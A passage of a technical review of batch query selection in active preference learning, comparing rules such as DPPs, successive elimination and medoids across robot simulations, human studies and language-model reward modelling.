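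Bıyık and colleagues use a rule of thumb to set σ. They take the expected distance between two nearest points when k points are scattered at random in a cube with sides of length 1 and one dimension per feature. Questions about as close as chance would put them should then count as fairly similar. "Two nearest points" could mean either the closest pair overall or any point and its nearest neighbour. For ten points in four dimensions, the first distance averages about 0.26 and the second about 0.4.

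The rule also assumes that the ψ vectors fill such a cube. If every feature runs from 0 to 1, the differences run from −1 to 1, so the vectors lie in a cube with sides twice as long. The high-scoring questions in the reduced set may fill only a small part of it. Setting σ from the distances within the reduced set would avoid this mismatch and let σ adapt as the belief changes.

In the 2019 paper, the researchers chose γ by simulation, which required no answers from people. They created 100 reward functions per task, had simulated users answer according to them, and compared different values of γ before running the real test on 100 new reward functions. They settled on γ = 1 for the Tosser robot and a simple linear system, 4 for the Fetch arm and 0 for the driving task, but reported that the effect was slight and the best value hard to pick. In 2024 they used γ = 1 throughout.

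γ probably has little effect because of the reduced set. The 200 questions were the best of 100,000, so their scores were presumably close together, and raising nearly equal numbers to a higher power leaves them nearly equal. A value of zero worked for driving, which suggests that the reduction to 200 had already provided most of the benefit of using the scores in that task. γ would matter more with a larger reduced set.

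Zhan, Li and Chan (2021), in *Multiple-criteria Based Active Learning with Fixed-size Determinantal Point Processes*, criticise the extra weighting parameter and present a DPP for classification that balances information and difference without one. But leaving γ out of the kernel has the same effect as fixing it at 1, so the balance depends on the units used to measure information and similarity. In his thesis, Bıyık recommends the simpler rules for large batches or when one wants to avoid tuning.

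Both rules as published use Euclidean distance, so they treat a question and its mirror image as very different. Successive elimination can instead use the corrected distance suggested for medoids, which is the shorter of the distances to a question and to its mirror image. But putting that distance into the DPP's Gaussian formula can produce an invalid kernel. For example, four ψ vectors of length 1 at 0, 45, 90 and 135 degrees, with equal scores and σ = 1, would have a negative determinant, which would give the set a negative probability. A safe alternative is to add each question's similarity to the other's mirror image, exp(−‖ψᵢ + ψⱼ‖² / 2σ²), to S_ij and then rescale the matrix so that every question has a similarity of 1 with itself.

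## How large a batch should be, and what is guaranteed

The programmer chooses the batch size, k, whichever rule is used to fill the batch. Bıyık and colleagues used batches of ten in most of their experiments. Larger batches save computing time and let more people answer at once, but their questions are chosen using an older belief about preferences, so learning the same amount takes more questions.

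### A case where the best size is three

If one person answers all the questions and the computer updates the belief only between batches, then

total time = (rounds × computing time per round) + (questions × answering time)

Raising k lowers the first term and raises the second. In the robot speed example, the ideal speed lies between 0 and 10 metres per second and the person makes no mistakes. A batch of k evenly spaced cuts divides the remaining interval into k + 1 equal parts, and the answers show which part contains the ideal. To narrow the interval to 0.01 metres per second, a thousandth of the range, the computer needs enough rounds for (k + 1)^rounds to reach 1,000. Suppose each round takes 30 seconds of computing, roughly as in the 2024 timings, and each answer takes 10 seconds.

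| Batch size | Rounds | Questions | Computing (s) | Answering (s) | Total (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 300 | 100 | 400 |
| 2 | 7 | 14 | 210 | 140 | 350 |
| 3 | 5 | 15 | 150 | 150 | 300 |
| 5 | 4 | 20 | 120 | 200 | 320 |
| 9 | 3 | 27 | 90 | 270 | 360 |
| 31 | 2 | 62 | 60 | 620 | 680 |
| 999 | 1 | 999 | 30 | 9,990 | 10,020 |

Batches of three are the fastest. Asking one question at a time requires the fewest answers, but the person spends three quarters of the time waiting for the computer. A single batch of 999 removes nearly all the waiting, but the person spends almost three hours answering.

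The best batch size depends on the ratio of computing time to answering time. If computing took no time, the best size would be one. If it took 300 seconds per round, as it might with a model that is slow to refit, the best size would be nine. The required precision doesn't affect the best size, except through rounding to whole rounds, because a stricter target multiplies every total time by the same factor.

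With enough annotators, the cost of the answers limits the batch size, rather than the time they take. If there are as many annotators as questions in the batch, and they all share the same preferences, each round takes 40 seconds whatever the batch size. The batch of 999 would then be the fastest, but it would use 999 answers when ten would be enough.

Batching also wastes fewer questions when there are more features, because a batch can then divide the belief into more parts. Suppose the computer needs 20 bits of information about w in the driving simulator, which has four features, and the times are the same as before. If every batch split the belief into as many equally likely parts as the geometry allows, batches of eight would be fastest, taking 330 seconds in total, compared with 390 for batches of ten and 800 for single questions. Real batches split the belief less evenly, so this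 calculation overstates their advantage, but it suggests that ten is a reasonable size for a task like driving.

### The 2018 guarantee

Bıyık and Sadigh proved that two of their rules, top-k selection and successive elimination, remove at least 1 − ε times as much volume as the best adaptive strategy, provided they ask b ln(1/ε) times as many questions, where b is the batch size. An adaptive strategy chooses each question using all the earlier answers. For b = 10 and ε = 0.1, the rules must ask about 23 times as many questions. If the best adaptive strategy asks 20, the guarantee requires about 460, or 46 batches.

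The theorem rests on three assumptions:

1. Sampling a pool introduces no error, so the pool contains the best of all possible questions.
2. The person answers according to the logistic curve and the computer updates the belief with the same curve, so the capped approximation introduces no error.
3. The weight samples represent the belief exactly, and the optimiser finds the true optimum.

The first step of the proof comes from the 2017 work on asking one question at a time. Volume removal has diminishing returns, so a method that always asks the best single question removes at least 1 − ε times as much volume as the best strategy if it asks ln(1/ε) times as many questions. The reasoning is much the same as for the 63% guarantee.

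The second step shows that every batch contains the best single question. Top-k selection includes it by definition. Successive elimination drops a question only when it is paired with a higher-scoring one, so it never drops the highest-scoring question. Bıyık and Sadigh then assume, pessimistically, that the other b − 1 questions remove nothing. Under this assumption, the method needs as many rounds of b questions as the one-at-a-time method needs questions.

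The bound therefore does not establish any gain from batching. If a batch method did no better than the bound, then according to the time formula it would spend as long computing as the one-at-a-time method and ten times as long on answers. The bound would also hold if each batch contained one good question and nine blank ones, so it gives no reason to prefer successive elimination to top-k selection.

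A more serious weakness is that the computer can remove volume without learning anything about the person. The first assumption makes questions with identical options available, and the second rules out the capped approximation, so these questions score highest. A computer that asked only these questions would learn nothing, yet the theorem would still hold because the computer would remove as much volume on average as any strategy could.

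The theorem does not cover medoids or boundary medoids, because both can leave out the highest-scoring question. In the seven-question example, the boundary rule discards that question in the first step. If every question in the reduced set removed at least 90% as much volume as the best one, the same argument would give a slightly weaker guarantee, with a factor of 26 instead of 23. That condition is plausible when the reduced set is the top 0.04% of the pool, but the researchers would have to check it in every round.

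The greedy version of the DPP rule and step-by-step selection both begin with the highest-scoring question, so the second step of the proof applies to them too. The first step, however, is a result about volume removal, and Bıyık and colleagues had switched to mutual information by 2024. Their paper no longer includes the convergence theorem, and its only theorem is about how closely their rounding method approximates the most probable batch. They don't explain the omission, but the change of score may be one reason, since it would have required a new first step.

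Kirsch and colleagues argue that, under ideal conditions, choosing images one at a time is at least as good as choosing them in batches. Their derivation assumes that learning the labels of earlier images always reduces the information left in the next one. That assumption can fail, because a surprising answer may make another question more valuable. But a simpler argument supports the same conclusion for the next question. A method that uses the earlier answers can still select whatever question the batch rule would have selected, so choosing the best question for each possible set of answers cannot be worse on average.

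### Tests at different batch sizes

Bıyık and Sadigh varied the batch size on an artificial linear system whose control inputs are themselves the features, so random inputs cover the feature space evenly and the dynamics of a particular robot can't affect the result. They chose questions by successive elimination, simulated a person who made errors according to the logistic curve, and averaged the results over ten runs. In 2024, Bıyık and colleagues varied the batch size in the Driver task with the DPP rule, using 100 random weight vectors. They measured alignment, computing time per question, and the probability the learned model assigned to answers it had not been trained on.

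Both papers present these results as a trade-off between the number of questions and the time needed to compute them. Neither includes the time a person takes to answer, which is needed to find the best batch size. In the Driver test, the reduced set also changed with the batch size k. The researchers kept it at 20 times the batch size (N = 20k), so larger batches came from sets that reached further down the ranking. If they also kept their rule of thumb for the DPP's distance setting σ, then σ changed with k as well.

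The linear system also shows that an outdated belief slows learning per question. The one-at-a-time method learned faster per question there than every rule with batches of ten. It searched continuously while the batch rules chose from a pool, but continuous search is easy when the inputs are the features, so the comparison is cleaner than in Lunar Lander or Tosser, where continuous search failed.

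How much a larger batch hurts performance depends heavily on the selection rule. When Kirsch and colleagues trained a network on MNIST, top-k selection performed substantially worse as the batch grew from 1 to 40 images. BatchBALD did as well with ten images as with five, and only slightly worse with 40. With batches of ten, it took only marginally longer than top-k selection to train the network to 95% accuracy.

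Kirsch and colleagues suggest that noise in the estimates may explain the small drop at 40. This explanation is likely, because they used 100 belief samples, which puts the ceiling at about 6.6 bits. An image with ten possible labels can give up to 3.3 bits, so two images could in principle reach the ceiling. The estimates would provide little basis for choosing between candidates long before the fortieth image.

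Other classification experiments found almost no loss from batching. Zhan and colleagues compared batches of one, five and ten on 14 small datasets, scoring each method by the area under its curve of performance against the number of labels, where 1 is perfect. On average, larger batches lowered the score of their DPP method by at most about 0.005, which they take as evidence that the DPP keeps batches diverse. But a simple rule that picks the items the classifier is least sure of lost no more than 0.004, so redundancy evidently does very little harm on these datasets. The measure is also insensitive, as Zhan and colleagues partly acknowledge, because all the curves start and end at the same points and most level off after half the budget.

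Ober and colleagues used batches of 1, 10 and 50 photographs and plotted accuracy against time, but they counted only the time spent choosing images, not training the network. Larger batches mainly save training time, so readers can use the plots to compare two selection methods at the same batch size, but not to tell which size is best overall.

### Letting the size change

Bıyık and Sadigh suggested starting with small batches and increasing their size, because the first questions are more informative than later ones. The computer could then use those informative answers sooner and still save computing time in the later rounds. Bıyık and colleagues repeated the suggestion in 2024 and still described it as a matter for further research.

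In the speed example, growing batches would do worse than equal ones. Five batches of three cuts narrow the interval by a factor of 4⁵ = 1,024. Batches of one, two, three, four and five also contain 15 questions in five rounds, but they narrow it by a factor of only 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 6 = 720. Shrinking batches would give the same factor, since the order makes no difference. If the person never makes mistakes and the pool contains fine enough cuts, answers are as informative in the last round as in the first.

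The case for increasing the batch size over time is stronger when people make errors. Late in learning, the remaining weight vectors are nearly alike, so the questions that still separate them tend to offer options of almost equal reward, and the person's answers are nearly random. Each answer then changes the belief very little, so choosing a large batch without waiting for answers does little harm. Waiting is more useful early on, when an answer can still change the belief a great deal.

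Batches should not grow too large, though, because this delays the decision to stop. If the last batches are the largest, the computer may ask many questions after the remaining ones have become nearly worthless.

The time formula suggests a way to set the size anew in each round. Step-by-step selection already calculates how many bits each question adds to the batch. The computer could stop adding questions when the next one would give fewer bits per second of answering time than the round as a whole gives per second, computing time included. In the speed example, with 30 seconds of computing and ten per answer, the calculation runs as follows:

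| Questions in the batch | Bits added by the last question | Total bits | Seconds | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 40 | 0.025 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 50 | 0.030 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 2 | 60 | 0.033 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 70 | 0.032 |

The computer would stop at three questions, the same batch size as in the first table. It can stop once the rate falls because, with diminishing returns, more questions cannot raise the rate above its peak. When answers are so noisy that they barely overlap, each extra question adds nearly as much as the one before, and the batch grows without a preset schedule.

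This rule follows from the arithmetic, but only an experiment could show how well it works with real people. The rule would need an upper limit on batch size, because estimates of joint information become less reliable as the batch grows. It would also need the time each answer takes, which the computer could measure during the first batch.

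## How the selection rules compare in tests on robots and people

To compare selection rules, researchers usually replace the person with a program. They draw a random weight vector, have the program answer every question as someone with those weights would, and track how quickly the computer's estimate approaches the true vector. Their main measure is alignment, the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. An alignment of 0.95 means an angle of 18 degrees. If the ψ vectors of new questions were spread evenly over all directions, the estimate would predict the wrong answer to one question in ten. At an alignment of 0.99, the angle is 8 degrees and the error rate is 4.5%.

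### Four rules on a linear system

Bıyık and Sadigh made the first comparison in 2018, on the artificial linear system they also used to test different batch sizes. The simulated person sometimes made errors, every batch contained ten questions, and they ran each rule ten times. Top-k selection performed worst, followed by medoids, boundary medoids and successive elimination, which performed best. All four led to faster learning than random questions but slower learning than questions asked one at a time.

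The three rules that diversify the batch were all significantly better than top-k selection (p < 0.05), and successive elimination was significantly better than medoids. Boundary medoids ranked between those two, but the evidence separating it from either was weaker (p < 0.13).

Even the significant differences are less certain than they look. Bıyık and Sadigh used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which checks whether the differences between paired results consistently favor one rule. They paired the rules across ten runs and nine numbers of questions, which apparently gives 90 pairs. But a rule that is ahead after 30 questions will usually still be ahead after 40 in the same run, so these pairs provide much less evidence than the 90 independent pairs the test requires.

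Bıyık and Sadigh also tried the rules on five robot tasks, with simulated users who never made mistakes. Successive elimination was best in Mountain Car and Tosser, but they found it hard to tell which batch rule was best in Driver, Lunar Lander and Swimmer.

In 2019, Bıyık and colleagues added the determinantal point process (DPP) and compared the rules on four tasks. The DPP performed best on three and tied with successive elimination on the fourth, the linear system. However, the researchers had tuned the DPP's γ setting for each task, which gave it an advantage over the other rules, which had nothing comparable to tune.

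Bıyık's thesis gives more detail on what appears to be the same experiment, with 100 questions for each reward function. Boundary medoids beat both medoids and top-k selection in every task. Plain medoids beat top-k selection only in Tosser, so these tests give little support for clustering without the boundary step. In Fetch, successive elimination only tied with boundary medoids, and its lead over top-k selection was marginal (p ≈ 0.06).

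### Six rules on five robot tasks

Bıyık and colleagues ran a larger comparison in 2024, using Fetch, Driver, Tosser, Lunar Lander and Swimmer. In each task, they tested every rule on 100 random weight vectors, with 60 questions to learn each one. They allowed 90 questions in Lunar Lander because it has six features, the most of any task. The simulated users never made errors, but the computer still updated its belief as if they might. This time γ was 1 in every task.

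For each weight vector, the researchers calculated the area under the curve of alignment against the number of questions. The area is larger if a rule's estimates approach the true weights early, as well as if they finish close to them. Each weight vector contributes one area per rule, so the signed-rank tests no longer count the same run several times.

The overall order from best to worst was DPP, successive elimination, simulated annealing on the joint objective, boundary medoids, medoids and top-k selection. The table compares each rule with the next one in that order.

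| Comparison | Tasks where the first was better | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| DPP and successive elimination | Fetch, Driver, Tosser, Swimmer | Successive elimination came first in Lunar Lander |
| Successive elimination and annealing | Fetch, Tosser, Lunar Lander, Swimmer | About equal in Driver |
| Annealing and boundary medoids | Fetch, Driver, Tosser, Lunar Lander | Boundary medoids better in Swimmer |
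| Boundary medoids and medoids | All five | – |
| Medoids and top-k selection | Fetch, Driver, Tosser, Swimmer | About equal in Lunar Lander |

Most of these differences have p-values below 0.005. The three weakest, with p-values only below 0.05, all involve boundary medoids, which lost to annealing in Fetch but beat it in Swimmer, where they also lost to successive elimination. Comparing six rules in pairs on five tasks gives 75 comparisons, and if all the rules were equally good, three or four of those would pass the 0.05 level by chance. The middle of the ranking is therefore less certain than its two ends.

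The p-values measure how consistent an advantage is, not how large it is. With 100 weight vectors, a rule can reach p < 0.005 by winning about two thirds of them, even if it wins each by very little. Bıyık and colleagues plot the learning curves but don't state how many questions the better rules save, which a programmer would need to know to decide whether the DPP is worth its extra settings.

Lunar Lander is the most puzzling task, because medoids gained nothing there over top-k selection. Successive elimination clearly beat top-k selection in this task, so the top-k batches must have contained redundancy, even though six features gave the best questions many directions to point in. A more likely explanation for the medoid result is that random actions mostly produce similar descents, which crowd one region of the pool. K-medoids would then place several medoids in that region, whereas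 successive elimination would thin it out. Nobody has tested this explanation, which would require looking at how the ψ vectors in the reduced set are distributed.

Testing with error-free users probably overstates how much diversity would help with real people, because diversity helps less when people make mistakes. The rules might still rank in the same order when users make mistakes, as they did on the noisy linear system in 2018, but the gaps between them should shrink.

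The ranking also depends on alignment alone. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers have found drawbacks in this measure. In later tests they add a second measure, the probability that the learned model assigns to answers that were not used to train it, but they did not use it to rank the six rules. The two measures could give different rankings if a rule led to an estimate of w whose direction was accurate on average but whose errors fell on features that differ a great deal between trajectories.

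### Why annealing came third

Annealing is the only one of the six rules that searches directly for the batch with the highest joint mutual information, which the other five only approximate. It did worse than two of the others mainly because the researchers capped its running time, which left about four seconds to search for each batch of ten.

If an ordinary laptop can score roughly 200 batches a second by going through their answer patterns, annealing could have tried about 800 batches in the time it had. Any batch of ten has 1,900 neighbours that differ from it by one question, so the search could not have tried every swap from its starting batch. A faster program would have tried more, but still only a tiny fraction of all possible batches.

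The time limit is also somewhat arbitrary, because it depends on how Bıyık and colleagues programmed successive elimination, the slowest of their own rules. If their program had sorted the distances only once, annealing would have had almost no time to search and might have finished last.

The result therefore shows that the DPP and successive elimination do better than annealing when each has a few seconds to run. It gives little reason to doubt the joint objective, since even this brief annealing search beat medoids and top-k selection in all five tasks.

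Another possible reason for the two losses is that joint mutual information counts everything the answers reveal about w, including its length, which alignment ignores. A batch could therefore carry less information in total but more about the direction of w. One could test the two explanations by having each rule choose a batch from the same belief and calculating the joint mutual information of every batch. The losses would be due to the search if annealing's batches scored lower than the DPP's, and to the objective if they scored higher. Bıyık and colleagues don't report these figures. They also didn't include step-by-step greedy selection, which maximises the same objective and should need only about a second per batch.

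### Against single questions and random ones

The one-at-a-time method learned poorly in Lunar Lander and Tosser in both the 2018 and the 2024 tests, although it uses every answer before choosing the next question. Bıyık and Sadigh suspected that the cause was its continuous search, which can stop at a local optimum when much better questions exist elsewhere. The batch rules score a pool of questions spread over the whole feature space, so they can't fail in this way.

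The shape of the score must explain the failures in Tosser and Lunar Lander better than the size of the search does. A question in Tosser has only eight action values to choose, the fewest of any task, and one in Lunar Lander has 20. The method worked better in Driver, which also has 20, and in Swimmer, which has 48. In Tosser, a slight change in the throw can change which basket is closest to the object, which could easily create many small peaks in the score.

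Other studies report mixed results with continuous search. *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) found that directly maximising mutual information often ends at a local peak and wastes questions. In *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (2026), however, a continuous search matched or beat selection from a pool in every test on a simple wheeled robot. Those questions were about a controller's settings, so the search did not have to find whole sequences of actions. The poor results in Lunar Lander and Tosser are therefore evidence against one kind of search in two tasks, and do not show that choosing questions in batches yields more information per question.

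Random questions are a useful baseline because they take almost no computation to choose. In the 2018 tests on the linear system, every batch rule beat them, including top-k selection, which had done worse than random choice in the image experiments with duplicated digits. In 2024, Bıyık and colleagues compared random questions only with the DPP, which was clearly better. They attributed the poor performance of random questions to redundancy.

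Bıyık and colleagues also plotted alignment against computing time for the first four minutes. In Driver, that is enough time to compute eight batches, or 80 questions, but only six questions asked one at a time, so the DPP predictably came out far ahead. If answering time also counted, at ten seconds per answer, the person could in four minutes answer about 18 questions asked in batches, or five asked one at a time. The batch method would then collect three or four times as many answers, rather than thirteen times as many.

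### Ten people, two tasks

Bıyık and Sadigh's 2018 study is the main test of these batch rules on people, and the 2024 paper reports it again in more detail. Ten people aged 18 to 53, none of whom had used the simulators before, each answered 150 questions in Driver and 150 in Tosser. The computer chose the questions in batches of ten by successive elimination, using volume removal as the score.

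For Driver, the researchers asked participants to aim for safe and efficient driving. After about 70 questions, the learned rewards produced sensible steering in a scenario where the researchers had fixed the speed. Eight of the ten participants had very similar preferences. Of the remaining two, one preferred hitting the other car to leaving the road, and one regarded some collisions as near misses, acceptable for the sake of speed. The weight estimates for these two were also less certain.

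In Tosser, the participants could aim for either of two baskets, and about 100 questions were enough for reasonable results. Three people preferred the nearer basket. Most of the others preferred the farther one but disagreed about the second-best outcome. Some chose the nearer basket, while others chose a long throw that missed, because it was at least an attempt at the farther one. A linear reward can represent both views by giving different weights to the length of the throw and the distance to the closest basket. A last group didn't know how to judge an object that fell between the baskets, so the computer's estimates of their preferences were much less certain.

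The study shows that people can answer 150 batch questions and that the answers lead to different behaviour for people with different aims. However, its measure of success was loose because real people have no known weight vector to compare with, so the researchers judged from the resulting behaviour that 70 or 100 questions were enough. They did not test whether the learned rewards predicted answers to new questions.

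Every participant answered questions chosen by successive elimination, so the study can't show whether that rule is better than medoids, top-k selection or random questions when people answer. The study also used the older score, whereas *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (2025) calls information gain the standard choice. It didn't test the DPP, which came first in the simulations.

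The Driver results also raise doubt about whether the selection rule that does best in simulation would be best for real people. The simulations treated all directions of w as equally likely, so many of the simulated drivers wanted to leave their lane or hit other cars, while real drivers mostly had similar preferences. A computer that started from a belief based on earlier participants could probably skip many of its first questions, and the same selection rule might not be best for learning the finer differences that remained.

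### The return to single questions

No independent group appears to have repeated the ranking. The 2018, 2019 and 2024 tests all come from Bıyık, Sadigh and their co-authors, and the tests share many assumptions. The researchers wrote the features by hand, and the true rewards were linear in those features, so the learned reward function always had the correct form. The robot tasks in the 2024 tests lasted only 2 to 19 time steps. Under these conditions, the agreement between the tests supports the broad result that diversity helps, and that successive elimination and the DPP provide it better than plain clustering.

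Several robotics groups have gone back to single questions. Tung, Hayes and Roncone (2025) say in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning* that batches let people answer in parallel, but their method asks one question at a time. It draws weight vectors from the belief, keeps a varied subset, finds the best trajectory for each, and asks about the pair of these trajectories with the highest mutual information. It therefore diversifies the guesses about w instead of the questions. The method also changes the environment, for instance by swapping grass for gravel, to expose preferences that the original scene would hide.

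In the 2026 user study, 25 people answered six questions per task with each of three methods. Tung and colleagues compared the learned rewards with those the instructions implied. With their method, the median correlation was 0.97 in a table-top task and 0.78 in a navigation task. With questions from a pool of random trajectories in random environments, it was 0.75 and 0.57, although the table-top difference was not statistically significant. Participants also rated the questions from Tung and colleagues' method as easier to answer, with a median of 6 out of 7 compared with 4.5 for the random pool.

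This matters for batches because the batch experiments also built their pools from random actions. Simulated users can compare two aimless trajectories as easily as two sensible ones, but people may find the aimless ones hard to compare. A batch rule could instead choose from a pool in which every trajectory is the best one for some plausible w, but this has not yet been tested.

*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) likewise chose single questions by mutual information and resampled the belief after every answer. Twelve people answered ten questions per task in each of four conditions. A batch of ten would have used every question before any answer could update the belief. In simulations, the robot started from demonstrations and discarded what these seemed to imply about features the teacher had neglected. This raised the reward of the chosen trajectories by 13% after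 five questions, compared with the standard method. A better starting belief can therefore reduce the number of questions needed without changing the selection rule.

Merker and colleagues also found in their study with people that the robot's estimate of the reward improved significantly when it told participants which feature it was unsure about. The usual answer model assumes that people weigh every feature equally carefully in every comparison, but evidently they don't. The simulated users in the batch tests leave out this uneven attention. A varied batch might make the problem worse, because each question would require attention to something different, but Merker and colleagues did not test batches.

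Faster computation has also weakened the original reason for batching. Dennler and colleagues measured 0.4 seconds to generate a question by information gain with four features and 6.3 seconds with 32. Their test searched feature vectors directly, without finding robot actions that would produce them, so these times are not comparable with the 36 seconds per question in Driver. But where such a search is possible and there are only a few features, the person hardly waits, so the best batch size for a single person is close to one.

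The same experiments suggest that the rankings of the batch methods may not carry over to larger feature spaces. Dennler and colleagues had 100 simulated users rank four options at a time. They compared information gain with their own method, which looks for options the person will like and uses k-means to keep them distinct. With four features, average alignment was 0.93 for information gain and 0.88 for their method. With 32 features, it was 0.37 for information gain and 0.52 for their method. The robot tasks in the batch comparisons had three to six features, where information gain works best.

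*Active Learning MPC Objective Functions from Preferences* (2026) describes a robotics rule that still selects pairs from a fixed pool, combining uncertainty with the diversity of the trajectories. Controllers trained on 20 comparisons chosen this way came closer to a controller trained on 280 than controllers trained on randomly chosen comparisons did. This independently supports the general idea of balancing information and diversity, but the experiment didn't compare the batch rules with one another.

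Batch selection lets several people answer questions in parallel, which is the advantage that faster computers cannot replace. The 2018 study did not test this, because it learned a separate reward function for each of its ten participants.

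## Batches for neural reward models and language models

Four or six hand-written features can describe how a car should drive, but nobody has such a list for what makes one summary or chatbot reply better than another. For language models, and for many robots, researchers therefore train a neural network as the reward function. The network takes a prompt and a response, or a stretch of robot behaviour, and outputs a number. The logistic formula still turns the difference between two such numbers into the probability of an answer. But a question no longer has a fixed ψ, because the network learns its own features and they change during training. Also, no sampler can draw a set of weight vectors that represents the belief when the network has billions of weights.

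### Substitutes for ψ and the belief

A common substitute for hand-written features is an embedding, the list of numbers in the last layer of a language model after it has processed a text. If researchers freeze the language model and train only a linear layer on top of it, the reward is w·h, where h is the embedding of a prompt and response. The vector ψ is the difference between the embeddings of the two responses. The linear model of the robotics papers then applies, with thousands of features instead of a handful. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) uses this setup with embeddings from Gemma 2, a small language model.

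If training changes the whole network, gradients can take the place of ψ. The gradient of a response's reward lists how much that reward would change if each weight moved slightly. Subtracting one response's gradient from the other's gives a vector for the question, and two questions with similar vectors would move the weights in similar directions. For a linear reward, the gradient is the list of features, so this vector is ψ. For a large network, the vector has one entry per weight and goes out of date with every update.

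An ensemble can replace the belief. Researchers train several networks separately on the same answers and treat each one as a sampled w. Fine-tuning a whole language model several times would take too much computation, so *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (Melo, Tigas and colleagues, 2024) puts several small networks, with a few million weights each, on top of one frozen language model. The paper scores a question by its mutual information, U, averaging over the networks.

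A few networks represent a belief much more crudely than a thousand samples do, so the estimated joint information of a batch of several hundred questions would reach its ceiling almost at once. Melo and colleagues reject joint scoring for another reason: they consider even BatchBALD's step-by-step version too slow at this scale. The networks can also share a blind spot and so agree on a wrong answer.

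### Retraining between rounds

With a neural reward model, updating the belief means retraining the networks. Melo and colleagues retrain from scratch after every batch so that earlier selections have less influence on later ones. In the robot speed example, an hour of retraining per round would raise the best batch size from three to 31. Two rounds of 31 questions would take a little over two hours, while ten single questions would take just over ten hours.

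Batches also suit the labelling process, because companies that train language models have many annotators working at once and answers arrive with a delay. Zhao and Jun think asking one question at a time is often infeasible for this reason, and they use batches of 50 in their experiments with real preference data.

### Spreading out the prompts

Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving tried top-k selection by mutual information on language models in 2022 and found no benefit over random questions. Melo and colleagues attribute this partly to poor uncertainty estimates and partly to redundancy, and their method, BAL-PM, adds a second term to the score to counter the redundancy:

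score = U(x, y₁, y₂) + β H(X ∪ {x})

Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the two responses, and X is the set of prompts chosen so far. H(X ∪ {x}) estimates the entropy of the chosen prompts in embedding space after adding x, so it is high when the prompts are spread out. β sets the weight of this entropy term.

Most of the entropy estimate stays the same when the computer adds a prompt, so it only has to calculate

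log D(x) − digamma(n(x) + 1) / d

D(x) is proportional to the distance from x to one of its near neighbours among all the prompts in the pool, n(x) is the number of chosen prompts within that distance, and d is the embedding's dimension. The digamma function grows roughly like a logarithm, so each additional chosen neighbour lowers the term by less. The first lowers it by 1/d, the second by 1/(2d) and the third by 1/(3d). Using the whole pool to compute D(x) matters early on, when the chosen prompts are too few to show which regions are crowded.

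Suppose the embedding has two dimensions and β is 0.1. Two questions about the same post have uncertainties of 0.20 and 0.19 bits, and a question about another post, equally far from its neighbours, has 0.17. Top-k selection would take both questions about the first post. BAL-PM takes the 0.20-bit question, then lowers the score of the 0.19-bit one by 0.1 × 1/2 = 0.05, so the question about the other post comes next. The model isn't retrained while the batch fills, so U stays fixed and only the counts change.

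In an embedding with thousands of dimensions, dividing by d makes the penalty for a neighbour already in the batch very small. By the formula, most of the entropy term then comes from log D(x), which favours isolated prompts even if the batch already contains similar ones.

The experiments used comparisons that people had already made between summaries of Reddit posts. Each answer stayed hidden until the program selected that question. The training data held 92,858 comparisons but only about 14,000 distinct posts, so each post appeared more than six times on average. Top-k selection often picked the same post more than once, and only about 70% of the posts in a batch were distinct. With BAL-PM, nearly every batch had no repeated posts until few unused posts remained.

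BAL-PM needed 33% fewer answers than random selection to predict held-out answers about Reddit summaries equally well. On summaries of news articles, a kind of text absent from the training data, it needed 68% fewer. Top-k selection did no better than random on Reddit, although it helped on the news articles. BAL-PM also beat methods that draw questions at random with probabilities based on their scores. The reduction was 31% to 33% whether the frozen language model had 7, 70 or 140 billion parameters.

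These are some of the best results for a diversified batch with real human answers, but they concern the reward model's predictions. Melo and colleagues left for later work the question of whether a language model trained with such a reward model gives better responses. They also acknowledge that BAL-PM could favour nonsensical prompts. If the language model's embeddings of meaningless strings are far apart, each string gets a high entropy score, although comparing two responses to it would provide very little information. They expect better language models to reduce this problem.

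Another limitation of the entropy term is that, by definition, it compares prompts rather than questions. Two pairs of summaries of the same post count as redundant even if one pair differs in length and the other in accuracy. Conversely, fifty posts that each come with a long and a short summary count as varied, although all fifty answers may reveal the same preference for brevity. However, because swapping a question's options leaves the prompt unchanged, the entropy term doesn't count the swapped question as new, whereas Euclidean distance between ψ vectors does.

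### Designing the whole set at once

Statisticians have an older way to choose a whole set of measurements, called optimal experimental design, and several research groups have applied it to preferences. For the logistic model, it starts from the information matrix of a batch:

M = Σ p(1 − p) ψψᵀ

The sum runs over the questions in the batch, and p is the probability that the person picks the first option. D-optimal design maximises the determinant of M, which minimises the volume of the region where w is likely to lie. G-optimal design minimises the largest uncertainty in any question's predicted reward gap.

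The determinant avoids two weaknesses of clustering by Euclidean distance. Swapping the two options turns ψ into −ψ but leaves ψψᵀ unchanged, so a question and its mirror image count as the same. Changing the units of a feature multiplies the determinant of every batch by the same number, so it does not affect which batch is chosen. With thousands of features and a batch of 50, however, the determinant is zero for every batch. Comparing batches then requires adding a small constant to the diagonal of M, which makes the choice depend on the units again.

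D-optimal design is also related to joint mutual information. If the belief about w is a normal distribution and each answer is treated as a noisy measurement of w·ψ, half the logarithm of the determinant, with the prior information added to M, equals the joint information plus a constant. In this approximation, the precision of the estimate of w depends on which questions are asked but not on the answers, so the computer could plan every question in advance and lose nothing. With real comparisons, batching does lose something, because the factor p(1 − p) depends on w. Zhao and Jun describe a 2024 method by Mukherjee and colleagues that fixes its whole allocation of questions in advance.

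The seven questions from the section on medoids show how this criterion differs from clustering. If every p is one half, the D-optimal batch of three is e, f and g. Its determinant, without the common factor, is 69.3, compared with 42.4 for the medoid batch of c, e and f. Questions e and g are near-copies, but their ψ vectors are long, so adding a noisy measurement of g to the batch of e and f reduces the volume more than adding one of c, whose vector is short. Like joint mutual information, the criterion assumes that errors are independent, so it allows repeats.

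Zhao and Jun argue that these designs aim at the wrong target. A reward model has to get the direction of each preference right, and a wide margin of uncertainty does no harm if the whole of it lies on one side of zero. For each question, they therefore take the estimated reward gap, m, and the half-width of its confidence interval, D, and score the question by

D − |m|

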